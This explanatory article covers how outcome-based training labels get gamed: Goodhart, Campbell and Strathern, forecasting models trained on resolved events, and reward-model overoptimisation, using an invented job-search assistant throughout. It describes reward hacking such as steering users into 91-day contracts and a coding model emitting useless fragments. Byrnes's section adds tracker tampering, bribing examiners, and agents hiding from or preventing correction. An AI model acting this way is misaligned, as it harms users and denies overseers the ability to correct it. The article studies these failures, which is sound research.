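# Gaming of outcome-based training labels and the drift of declared intent

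## What outcome-based labels are and why they are proxies

An outcome-based label, or outcome label, scores an AI system by something that happened in the world after the system acted or made a prediction. A coding assistant can be scored on whether its suggested edit is still in the programmer's file a day later, and a tutoring program on whether the pupil passed the exam. Developers use these scores to train systems, adjusting them to score higher. But the measurement rarely covers everything the developers want. For example, an edit can survive because nobody looked at it again. The goal is the result that the people who set up the training want, and a proxy is a measurable quantity they use in its place. The measured number can rise without bringing the goal any closer, and what a user said they wanted at the start can diverge from what the user, or the system, does later.

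A judgment label, by contrast, comes from a person or another model who rates an output without seeing what came of it. Raters can only score what is in front of them. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, press this point about scientific refereeing. A referee's score, they argue, is no gold standard of truth, because referees have little time and lean on cheap signals such as small benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. In their model referees properly check a fraction q of papers and judge the rest by appearances, with an error whose variance is r times the variance in the papers' true worth. The correlation between score and worth is then

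ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

If the error varies as much as the worth does (r = 1), checking half the papers gives a correlation of about 0.89, and checking none gives 0.71. With r = 4, checking half gives 0.71. The formula assumes that the error is unrelated to a paper's worth, which is optimistic once authors have learned which appearances are rewarded.

A program can check some answers immediately, without a rater and before anyone has used the result. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. These checks vary in how conclusive they are. You et al. divide the cost of a check by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1, to get an effective cost. A long proof may have a lower effective cost than a quick simulation that omits the mechanism of interest, because checking the proof settles the question.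 Outcome labels often involve a program too, such as a query to a payroll database, but that query retrieves a record of what happened to a person and does not test the advice they received.

A thumbs-up that a user gives after reading a reply is a judgment label, even though it comes from a real customer, while a record of whether that customer returned the next day is an outcome label. Return visits, clicks, replies and watch time are all engagement signals, meaning recorded user behaviour that many online services already collect.

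In an invented example, a company runs a job-search assistant, a chatbot that suggests vacancies, drafts applications and rehearses interviews. The company trains it on a single outcome label, which is 1 if the user is in paid work 90 days later and 0 if not. One user opens the first conversation with "I want a nursing job I will keep." This is the user's declared intent, meaning what a person says they want before acting. The term also covers what someone tells an AI agent to do and what the agent says it will do. The company has a similar goal, which is to get people into work that suits them and lasts. But the label is 1 for any paid job the user holds on day 90, even if it isn't in nursing or ends the next day.

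### Reward

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a system on a score of this kind. The system tries something, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes a little more likely in similar situations. These adjustments add up over many thousands of rounds. The system doesn't have to perceive or want the reward, because the reward is only a number in the update rule.

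Suppose the assistant can steer a would-be nurse towards a hospital post, which involves weeks of background checks, or towards a temporary warehouse contract. Of the users it steers to hospitals, 55 in 100 are in paid work on day 90; of those it steers to the warehouse, 80 in 100. If it recommends the warehouse with probability p, its average reward is

0.80p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.25p

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. Training therefore pushes towards the warehouse, and the user's opening sentence appears nowhere in the sum. How hard it pushes is a matter of optimisation pressure, the strength with which a process selects for high values of the label. More rounds of training add pressure, and so does picking the best scorer out of fifty candidate models.

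### From goal to changed behaviour

The company's wish for lasting, suitable work reaches the assistant only after several conversions:

goal → event → recorded outcome → label → reward → changed behaviour

Designing an outcome-based label begins with choosing an event to look for. Being in paid work on day 90 is easy to check and tends to go with what the designers want, but a user in a job they hate also meets it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models what is lost when an evaluation leaves out part of what the designers want. Reward hacking is the AI field's name for scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. In the model, a task has many aspects of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system divides a fixed budget of effort among them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the score, rather than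 the designer's real priorities, drives the system's behaviour. If the designer gives an aspect weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, its effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w. An aspect outside the evaluation has r = 0 and keeps only (1 − λ)w, so the system neglects it and the total value falls short of the best attainable.

The job search fits this model with three equally important aspects: that the user has a job, that the job is in nursing, and that it lasts. Only the first is scored, with the same weight the company would give it. If quality grows as the square root of effort and λ is 0.5, the system puts two thirds of its effort into the first aspect and a sixth into each of the others, where an even split would be best. The loss in total value is about 6 per cent. With λ at 0.9, it is about 31 per cent. Wang and Huang's theorem, which they present as proof that reward hacking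 is structural and not a bug, establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size. It also assumes that effort on one aspect does not improve another. In practice, a user who likes the job is more likely to be in it on day 90, so the label partly measures what it seems to leave out.

The company infers whether a user found work from a payroll match, a survey answer or a box the user ticked, and this record can be wrong. Payroll data miss cash work, and surveys reach only the users who still open the company's emails. A user who is tired of reminders may tick "yes, I found work" to stop them, which makes an assistant that sends annoying reminders look more successful than it is.

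The company must make further decisions to turn the record into a 1 or a 0. A cutoff at day 90 counts someone who loses the job on day 91 as a success, and someone who starts on a ward on day 95 after a slow background check as a failure. The company must also decide how to score users who never answered. If it drops them from the data, the assistant is not penalised for driving away the people it is failing. Scoring them 0 penalises the assistant for users who found a good job and stopped reading their email.

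The reward may combine the label with other terms, such as a penalty for long conversations, and someone has to guess the weights. Ninety days is also a long time to wait for a label, particularly for a developer who wants to train on live users' behaviour as it comes in. Developers may be tempted to reward something they can measure sooner, such as the number of interviews in the first fortnight, but that is a proxy for the label, which is already a proxy.

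Finally, a single number summarises the outcome of three months of conversation. It doesn't directly show which of two hundred messages mattered, so training may reinforce small talk along with good advice. Training also changes the assistant's behaviour, which changes the next batch of events. If the assistant predicts that a user has poor prospects and therefore sends them fewer vacancies, the prediction helps to bring about the result. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the outcome it is about.

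### Gaming, noise, error and fraud

Gaming means raising the recorded outcome in a way that does not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. The assistant games its label if it learns to steer users into 13-week warehouse contracts, which run for 91 days. Every record is true, because these users did have paid work on day 90, but the user who wanted to become a nurse is no closer to becoming one.

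Noise, by contrast, slows training without biasing it, because random errors in both directions largely cancel over enough users. A nurse who was happy on a ward gets a 0 if the hospital closes it on day 85, while another user who is a week away from dismissal still gets a 1.

Unintentional measurement errors can be systematic. Suppose the company's payroll match misses agency nurses because agencies file under a different code. Collecting more data will not correct this error, and training turns it into an opening for gaming. The assistant earns less reward for recommending agency nursing than for other work, so it gradually stops recommending agency jobs, which raises the recorded outcome at the users' expense.

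Fraud requires a person who knowingly falsifies something, such as a regional manager whose bonus depends on the placement rate and who enters employers that do not exist. Fraud is gaming under the definition above, but it is a narrow part of it and comparatively easy to address. An auditor who phones the employers will catch the manager but will find nothing wrong with the warehouse contracts.

All four concern the label, whereas intent drift is a gap that opens between what the user or the assistant declares and what they later do. By week six, the user who asked for nursing work may be applying for reception jobs, because the rent is due or because the assistant kept suggesting them. Or the assistant may say it will search only for nursing jobs and then send a warehouse job. The user's change may be sensible, since people learn things while looking for work, but the assistant's is harder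 to excuse.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

There are three classic statements of the weakness of proxies, and people often conflate them. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first, and the British economist Charles Goodhart discovered it independently.

Goodhart's version grew out of a failure at the Bank of England, which Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?*. In 1970 Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank found what looked like a stable relation between Britain's stock of money, national income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart's explanation is that banks,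 now free to compete, paid so much for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. That would have increased the recorded money stock without funding any spending. Other developed countries had similar trouble between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". By the 1997 memoir, the wording had changed to "will collapse" and the law applied to governments. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart admits that the evidence was thin and calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. An oil shock and a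 property crash had disrupted the same period. Broad money was also still of some use, since it surged and retreated before inflation did.

According to the same account, authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the figures. The popular versions omit this. If the company in the job-search case advertises its placement rate, it likewise has little reason to look closely at 13-week contracts.

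In the mid-1970s, Campbell made two claims about the evaluation of social programmes, which he called pessimistic laws. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example from policing shows both effects. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also distort the justice process itself by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed, some that the burglar had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but conceded that most of it was anecdotal.

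The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article on audit in British universities. Her example is the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern also shares much of Campbell's worry, since she argues that audit endangers the university life it examines.

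Goodhart's claim is about a relation between two quantities, Campbell's is about damage to the process being measured, and Strathern's is about a measure that no longer distinguishes good from bad. One of these problems can occur without the others. If students learn more and nearly all of them earn an upper second, the degree class stops distinguishing between them, although nobody has corrupted anything. The job-search company might close its nurse-retraining course because the course runs past day 90. This is the damage Campbell describes, and it could happen even if day-90 employment still predicted lasting work quite well among the remaining users.

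People now mostly treat the three as one, and use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people have optimized a useful metric so far that optimizing it further is useless or harmful, and sorts those cases into four kinds.

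## The argument that real results cannot be gamed

Goodhart's law concerns proxies, and some AI researchers think a result measured in the world is much harder to game than a judge's opinion. A persuasive answer may sway a judge, but it doesn't change whether it rained. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton, makes the best-known case for training on such results. It proposes "grounded rewards", signals that come from the environment itself. A health assistant could earn reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

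Silver and Sutton's main objection to judgment labels is that they cap performance. If raters don't recognise a good strategy, a system that learns from their ratings won't discover it. Two Google DeepMind systems learned without raters, with fixed rules settling every result. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

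A person's opinion can be a grounded reward. If a user bakes a cake from an assistant's recipe and reports that it was tasty, the report is an outcome label because it describes a consequence of the advice. An expert who rates the recipe without baking it gives a judgment label.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, go further than Silver and Sutton. They argue that human ratings and AI judges are only models of correctness, and that a strong enough optimiser eventually games any fixed model. They write, "Reality is the unique reward function that cannot be gamed, only predicted." They want AI systems to state their reasoning as claims with probabilities attached and to earn reward according to how the claims turn out. Many claims take a long time to settle, so a second model would estimate their results in the meantime, and developers would keep retraining it on settled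 claims.

Another argument is about cost. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers don't have to pay people to label forecasts about elections and court cases, because the eventual results show whether the forecasts were right.

### Four premises

The claim that real results cannot be gamed needs four premises:

1. Events in the world settle the result, and no judge does.
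2. The recorded outcome matches the result.
3. The result matches the goal.
4. The system cannot influence the result except by serving the goal.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, because the system can raise the recorded outcome only by doing what its designers want. Whether all four are true depends on the task.

Take a program that gives a probability p of rain at an airport tomorrow. A rain gauge supplies the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, and the program's penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)². A program that always answers 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25. If the real chance of rain is q, the average penalty is

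q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the program does best when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. All four premises hold here about as well as they ever do. The meteorologists want accurate probabilities, the gauge is rarely wrong about whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the weather. The program also can't pour water into the gauge, as a person could, because it only outputs a number.

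Now suppose the program forecasts whether a company's shares will close above $100 on Friday. The exchange publishes the closing price, so the record is very reliable. If the program's owner wants accurate probabilities, the Brier score still matches the goal. If the owner wants trading profits, it matches only loosely, because a program that copies the market's odds can score well and earn nothing. The forecast may also move the price if enough people trade on it.

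The job-search assistant does much worse. Whether a user is in paid work on day 90 is a matter of fact, but the payroll match misses agency nurses, and a 13-week warehouse contract counts as a success for someone who wanted a lasting nursing job. The assistant is also meant to influence the result, and it can do so by steering people into short contracts as well as by finding them good jobs.

The slogan about prediction fails when a system can affect the events it forecasts, because the system can then improve its score by changing those events instead of forecasting them better. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that a system rewarded for predicting reality might make reality more predictable in harmful ways, and they describe scoring it only on "a world the agent does not manipulate" as an open, safety-critical design problem. An agent could also tamper with the measuring equipment, delay settlement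 or stake its reward on easy claims. In their own comparison of reward sources, Reddy M and Karmakar rate outcome rewards as sound but only partly robust under optimisation pressure.

### Training forecasters on resolved events

Forecasting comes closest to meeting the premises, and training on outcomes has worked there. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on public events. The model read a question and some earlier headlines, gave a probability, and received a reward equal to minus the Brier score. It saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise the answers. The training set had 10,000 real questions, and the researchers later added about 100,000 generated by a program.

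They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each. The table compares the results with those of o1, a much larger OpenAI model that was among the best of its time. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies. When a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Lower is better in both columns.

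| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

In a trading simulation with one share per question, the trained model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 per cent. When it bet against a confident market, it did no better than chance. The simulation also left out the effect that real bets can have on prices.

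An accurate record of the result did not guarantee good training, however. In the standard version of the algorithm that Turtel and colleagues tried first, the model makes several forecasts for the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1 scores worse by 0.19. On average the forecast of 0.9 comes out ahead, by

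0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

But dividing by the standard deviation turns every such pair of rewards into +1 and −1, whatever the size of the difference. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

That is roughly what happened. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts fell in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share dropped to 7.9 per cent, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write gibberish. The researchers reduced both problems by adding penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. The final reward therefore combined the real-world outcome with a rating of the text.

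*Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. On the 293 human-written test questions, which came from the forecasting website Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training.

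Outcomes are still hard to train on, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Results are noisy, so a well-judged forecast of 80 per cent looks wrong one time in five. Many past events are useless for training because the model has already learned their outcomes. And a model can earn reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well, since a guess is often right.

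AI forecasters were already improving quickly by mid-2025. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 did significantly better than earlier models in Metaculus's contests for AI systems. They also describe a summer 2024 benchmark in which a leading language model had a Brier score of 0.122, the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and top human forecasters scored 0.096.

These results don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes, because the underlying models were also improving in other ways. In the 2024 benchmark, forecasting accuracy rose with models' general ability and with the computing power behind them. The comparisons of the same model before and after training are better evidence, and they show moderate gains.

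### Missing answers

Someone, or some program, has to determine what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model read later news and decided whether each event had occurred, without seeing the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors therefore add noise but don't make the reward depend on the forecaster's behaviour. This reduces the concern about collusion, but systematic error remains possible. If the second model tends to conclude that events newspapers ignored didn't happen, the forecaster will get more reward by predicting newspaper coverage, even though neither model sees the other's work.

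The researchers also discarded questions that the second model could not settle with high confidence. Discarding questions is a larger problem in live training. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions from 72 websites and gives an agent 500 of them every evening, all due to resolve the next day. The agent searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates rewards from the Brier score and updates the model. Three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training.

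Over five days, an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because some websites published late and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues dropped these questions from training. They describe the effect as wasted computation and lost training signal, but dropping questions can also bias the record, which is a flaw in the premise that the recorded outcome matches the result.

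Imagine a set of questions about whether a government will announce a decision by tomorrow, where the true answer is yes half the time. Announcements are easy to find, so suppose the system retrieves 90 per cent of the yes answers but only 40 per cent of the no answers. It then discards 35 per cent of the questions, much as FutureWorld did. Of those that remain, the share with a yes answer is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 0.69

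The Brier score now rewards a forecast of 69 per cent for events that happen half the time, even though every recorded answer is correct. How serious this is in practice depends on how much the discarded questions differ from the rest. Waiting longer before looking up the answers would help. Han and colleagues wait two days instead of one for a separate benchmark, which raises the share of questions that resolve. The job-search company has the same problem with users who never reply to its survey.

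FutureWorld's agents can also read the odds on betting sites while they search. An agent that copies those odds will score well without learning much about the events. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the goal. Copying is good enough for someone who only wants an accurate probability for tomorrow, but it won't produce a system that can forecast events nobody is betting on.

### Replacing a judge with results

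Outside forecasting, some of the most direct evidence comes from an experiment that replaces a judge's ratings with test results in otherwise identical training. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. In three of their four runs, the reward came from a reward model, a simple program that used surface features of the code to estimate how well the code would do on its tests. In one of these runs, they froze the reward model at the start. In another, they refitted it every 25 steps using test results for a tenth of the recent programs. In the third, they refitted it on the same schedule using ratings from an AI judge that read the programs without running them. In the fourth run, they tested every program and used the test score as the reward.

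| Source of reward | Final reward | Final test score | Best test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model refitted on AI judge's ratings | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen reward model, the reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615 while the test score fell to a tenth of its peak. By the end, the language model was writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Refitting the reward model on test results made the final test score about six times as high as with the frozen model. It also worked better than refitting on the judge's ratings, which differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. The comparison with the judge's ratings is more informative about the argument that real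 results cannot be gamed, because both reward models were updated equally often and only the source of the labels differed.

The evidence is thin, though, because each figure comes from a single run and the researchers chose a weak reward model so that gaming would show up quickly. The run that tested every program also ended well below its best score, and it used no reward model, so gaming of one can't explain the drop.

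A planned warning signal also failed. Reddy M and Karmakar had proposed monitoring "drift", the average difference between the reward model's estimates and the actual test results. When drift was high, developers would rely less on the estimates and check more results. Before the experiment, they predicted that drift would have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the amount by which reward exceeded test scores, but across 15 refits the correlation was 0.06. Refitting repaired the reward model, but developers could not have used drift to judge how much repair it needed.

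All four runs also treated unit tests as the truth. A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs that they don't cover. Unit tests are quick checks, not outcome labels. The experiment supports keeping a reward model up to date with whatever it is supposed to estimate, but it provides no evidence on whether the tests match what a programmer wants.

Judges are not always easy to game, either. In a separate experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar asked two Claude models to pick the best program from a batch without running any. They measured the ratio of each pick's test score to that of the best program in the batch. As batches grew from 2 programs to 32, the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73 for the weaker judge, but only from 0.86 to 0.82 for the stronger one, a drop that was not statistically significant. They count this against the strong form of their thesis, although harder problems or heavier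 optimisation might still defeat the stronger judge.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people follow bad advice to collect labels. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried a compromise in which evaluators see simulated consequences before rating the advice. Ordinarily evaluators have to guess how the advice will turn out, and a chatbot can make that guess more favorable by sounding optimistic. If the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, exaggerating no longer improves the rating, even when the simulation is imperfect.

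Liang and colleagues trained two shopping chatbots, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given with hindsight. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and gave the ratings. The researchers then recruited 200 people to each use one of the chatbots to shop for a product that had to meet a set requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot out of 5 immediately, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also calculated a utility score, which was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on price.

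| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one of them left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know what came of it. It is weaker evidence for training on simulated results in general, because the shopping task came with a table of product features that settled whether a purchase was suitable. The job-search company has no such table for checking whether a nurse will still like the ward in a year.

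### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but denies that grounded rewards would make it do what people want. Byrnes starts from their own examples. If a fitness assistant's reward depends on the steps that a wearable tracker registers, the assistant could score higher by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, so that the record no longer matched the steps taken. It could also force the user to exercise, which would produce real steps in a way the user did not want. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results five years from now could bribe or threaten the examiners.

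Silver and Sutton offer a partial reply by proposing a reward that can change. A neural network would select and combine measured signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, and the user's feedback would adjust that network over time. They describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the upper level and the measured signals at the lower one. They apply it to the thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips, and argue that signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise each other's targets when they notice someone gaming them, but acknowledge that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their claim is therefore that people can often correct gaming as it appears, not that real results cannot be gamed.

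Byrnes replies that user feedback is another measured signal, so a capable agent could get more of it by pressuring or manipulating the user. Byrnes also argues that flexibility in choosing a reward function doesn't help if every option in this "100-dimensional snake pit" is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

The main question is whether developers can keep correcting an agent as it gets better at planning. Byrnes accepts that they can currently train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change the reward if they don't like the result, but expects this to work only for a while. Once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction, Byrnes expects them to hide from it or prevent it. Silver is also cautious, saying in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

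The claim that every combination of signals is dangerous is a prediction about agents that plan far better than any system in these experiments. Byrnes does not apply it to the language models of 2025, which got most of their behaviour from imitating human text. But a system can find a trick like the paint shaker without planning well. If it happens to try something that moves the step counter without any walking, training will reinforce that behaviour.

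In the job-search case, the two-level scheme might mean asking users on day 90 whether they got the job they wanted, and giving paid work less weight in the reward when many say no. That would probably expose the 13-week warehouse contracts. But it would also reward the assistant for using the three months before the survey to persuade people who wanted to be nurses that they wanted warehouse work.

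## Why strong optimisation separates a measured outcome from the goal

A little training on day-90 employment may help the job-search company's users a lot, because the easiest way to get more of them into work is to write better applications. Problems arise later in training, when the easy improvements run out. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that these often occur together.

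### Four ways to come apart

Suppose the company tests fifty versions of the assistant on a few hundred users each, and keeps the version with the most users in paid work on day 90. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky. Perhaps a hospital near many of its users was hiring. This is the regressional kind, in which selecting for a high score selects for quality and for whatever else raised the score. If real quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, then on average only 9/(9 + 16), or 36 per cent, of a version's measured lead over the average is real. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest kind, since the highest scorer is usually still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems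 in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score.

In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the label outside the range in which anyone has compared it with the goal. The company's past placement rates may run from 50 to 70 per cent, with higher rates accompanying more lasting jobs. A rate of 95 per cent may be possible only if the assistant sends nearly everyone to employers who will take anybody. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the earlier relation may not hold at such extremes. The company may have fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line to a relation that bends just beyond the observed range. Or the relation may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. More data from the ordinary range could improve the curve but would not reveal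 the change. *Embedded Agency* therefore considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

Both of those can result from selection alone, while the causal kind requires someone to intervene. Past users who were employed on day 90 may often have been happy in the same job a year later, because a good match between person and job produces both. If the company starts paying employers to keep its users until day 91, the label will rise but the matches will be no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against learned reward models, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. This can happen even when the person intervening has misunderstood nothing, just as a planner with a perfect model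 of the wind can still build so many windmills that they slow it down.

The adversarial kind involves another party with goals of its own. A staffing agency might notice that the assistant favours employers with good day-90 figures, and rewrite its contracts to last 13 weeks (91 days). Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, such as a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, though the story may be a legend. The other party could in principle be the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results may not carry over to models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, which the models it studied were too weak to do.

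### Picking the best of many

In a simple case, the cost of regressional failure can be worked out exactly. Let P be a version's label score and G its value for the goal, both in standard deviations from the average. Assume that both follow the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve and that their correlation is ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 that is unrelated to P. The company tests N versions and keeps the one with the highest P. Since that choice depends only on P, it reveals nothing about Z, and the average Z of the chosen version is still 0. So, as Reddy M and Karmakar prove,

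average G of the winner = ρ × average of the highest P among N

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table of exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.86 for 10,000 draws. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's average value for the goal is half as high, at 1.25 with 100 candidates and 1.93 with 10,000. If one standard deviation on the goal means 4 more users per 100 in lasting, suitable work, the company gains 5 such users per 100 with 100 candidates and nearly 8 with 10,000.

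The goal keeps rising as long as ρ is positive, but more slowly than the label, so the label overstates the improvement by more and more. Picking the best of 10 candidates with a perfect label gains 1.54 standard deviations, while matching that gain with a label of ρ = 0.5 takes about 570 candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive an approximation for very large N, N to the power 1/ρ², which would give 10,000 here. They warn that it can greatly overstate the number of candidates required when N is small.

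Strathern's version of Goodhart's law still holds here in that, among the very top scorers, the label's correlation with the goal shrinks towards zero, making it less useful for identifying the best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving anyway. They show that it stays benign when the label's error is correlated with the goal, provided that both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error.

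When the data don't follow a bell curve, ρ is a poor predictor of the gain from selection. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, a scoring program with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 0.32 of the gain that a perfect check would have given. The AI judges that picked programs without running them did much better than their overall correlation of about 0.12 would suggest, because they were good at spotting the best candidates.

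Stronger selection can also lower the true score. In the smallest of these experiments, the candidates were four-step programs built from six arithmetic operations, and a simple model scored them by counting the operations. The true score of its picks peaked at around 512 candidates and dropped to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random pick. Picking by actual test results reached 0.83. In a richer set of programs, the scores levelled off without falling. The bell-curve model cannot produce a fall in the true score, so the fall in the smallest experiment must have another cause.

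### Errors with heavy tails

One possible cause of the separation is that errors in the measured outcome have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, when a label is the sum of the goal and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score usually comes from a very large error.

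Suppose half of all possible versions of the assistant are good for users (goal = 1) and half are useless (goal = 0). A version's score is its goal value plus an error independent of the goal. The table shows what share of the versions above a given score are good, for two kinds of error. The light-tailed error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

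| Minimum score | Good versions, light-tailed error | Good versions, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |

With the heavy-tailed error, selecting more strictly helps at first and then stops helping. To score 100, a good version needs an error of 99 and a useless one needs an error of 100, which is almost as likely.

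Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general form of this result. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavy tail, clearly heavier than the goal's, ever stricter selection returns the goal's average to its starting value. If the independent error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, which is the "catastrophe" of the title, users lose the gains from milder selection but end up no worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

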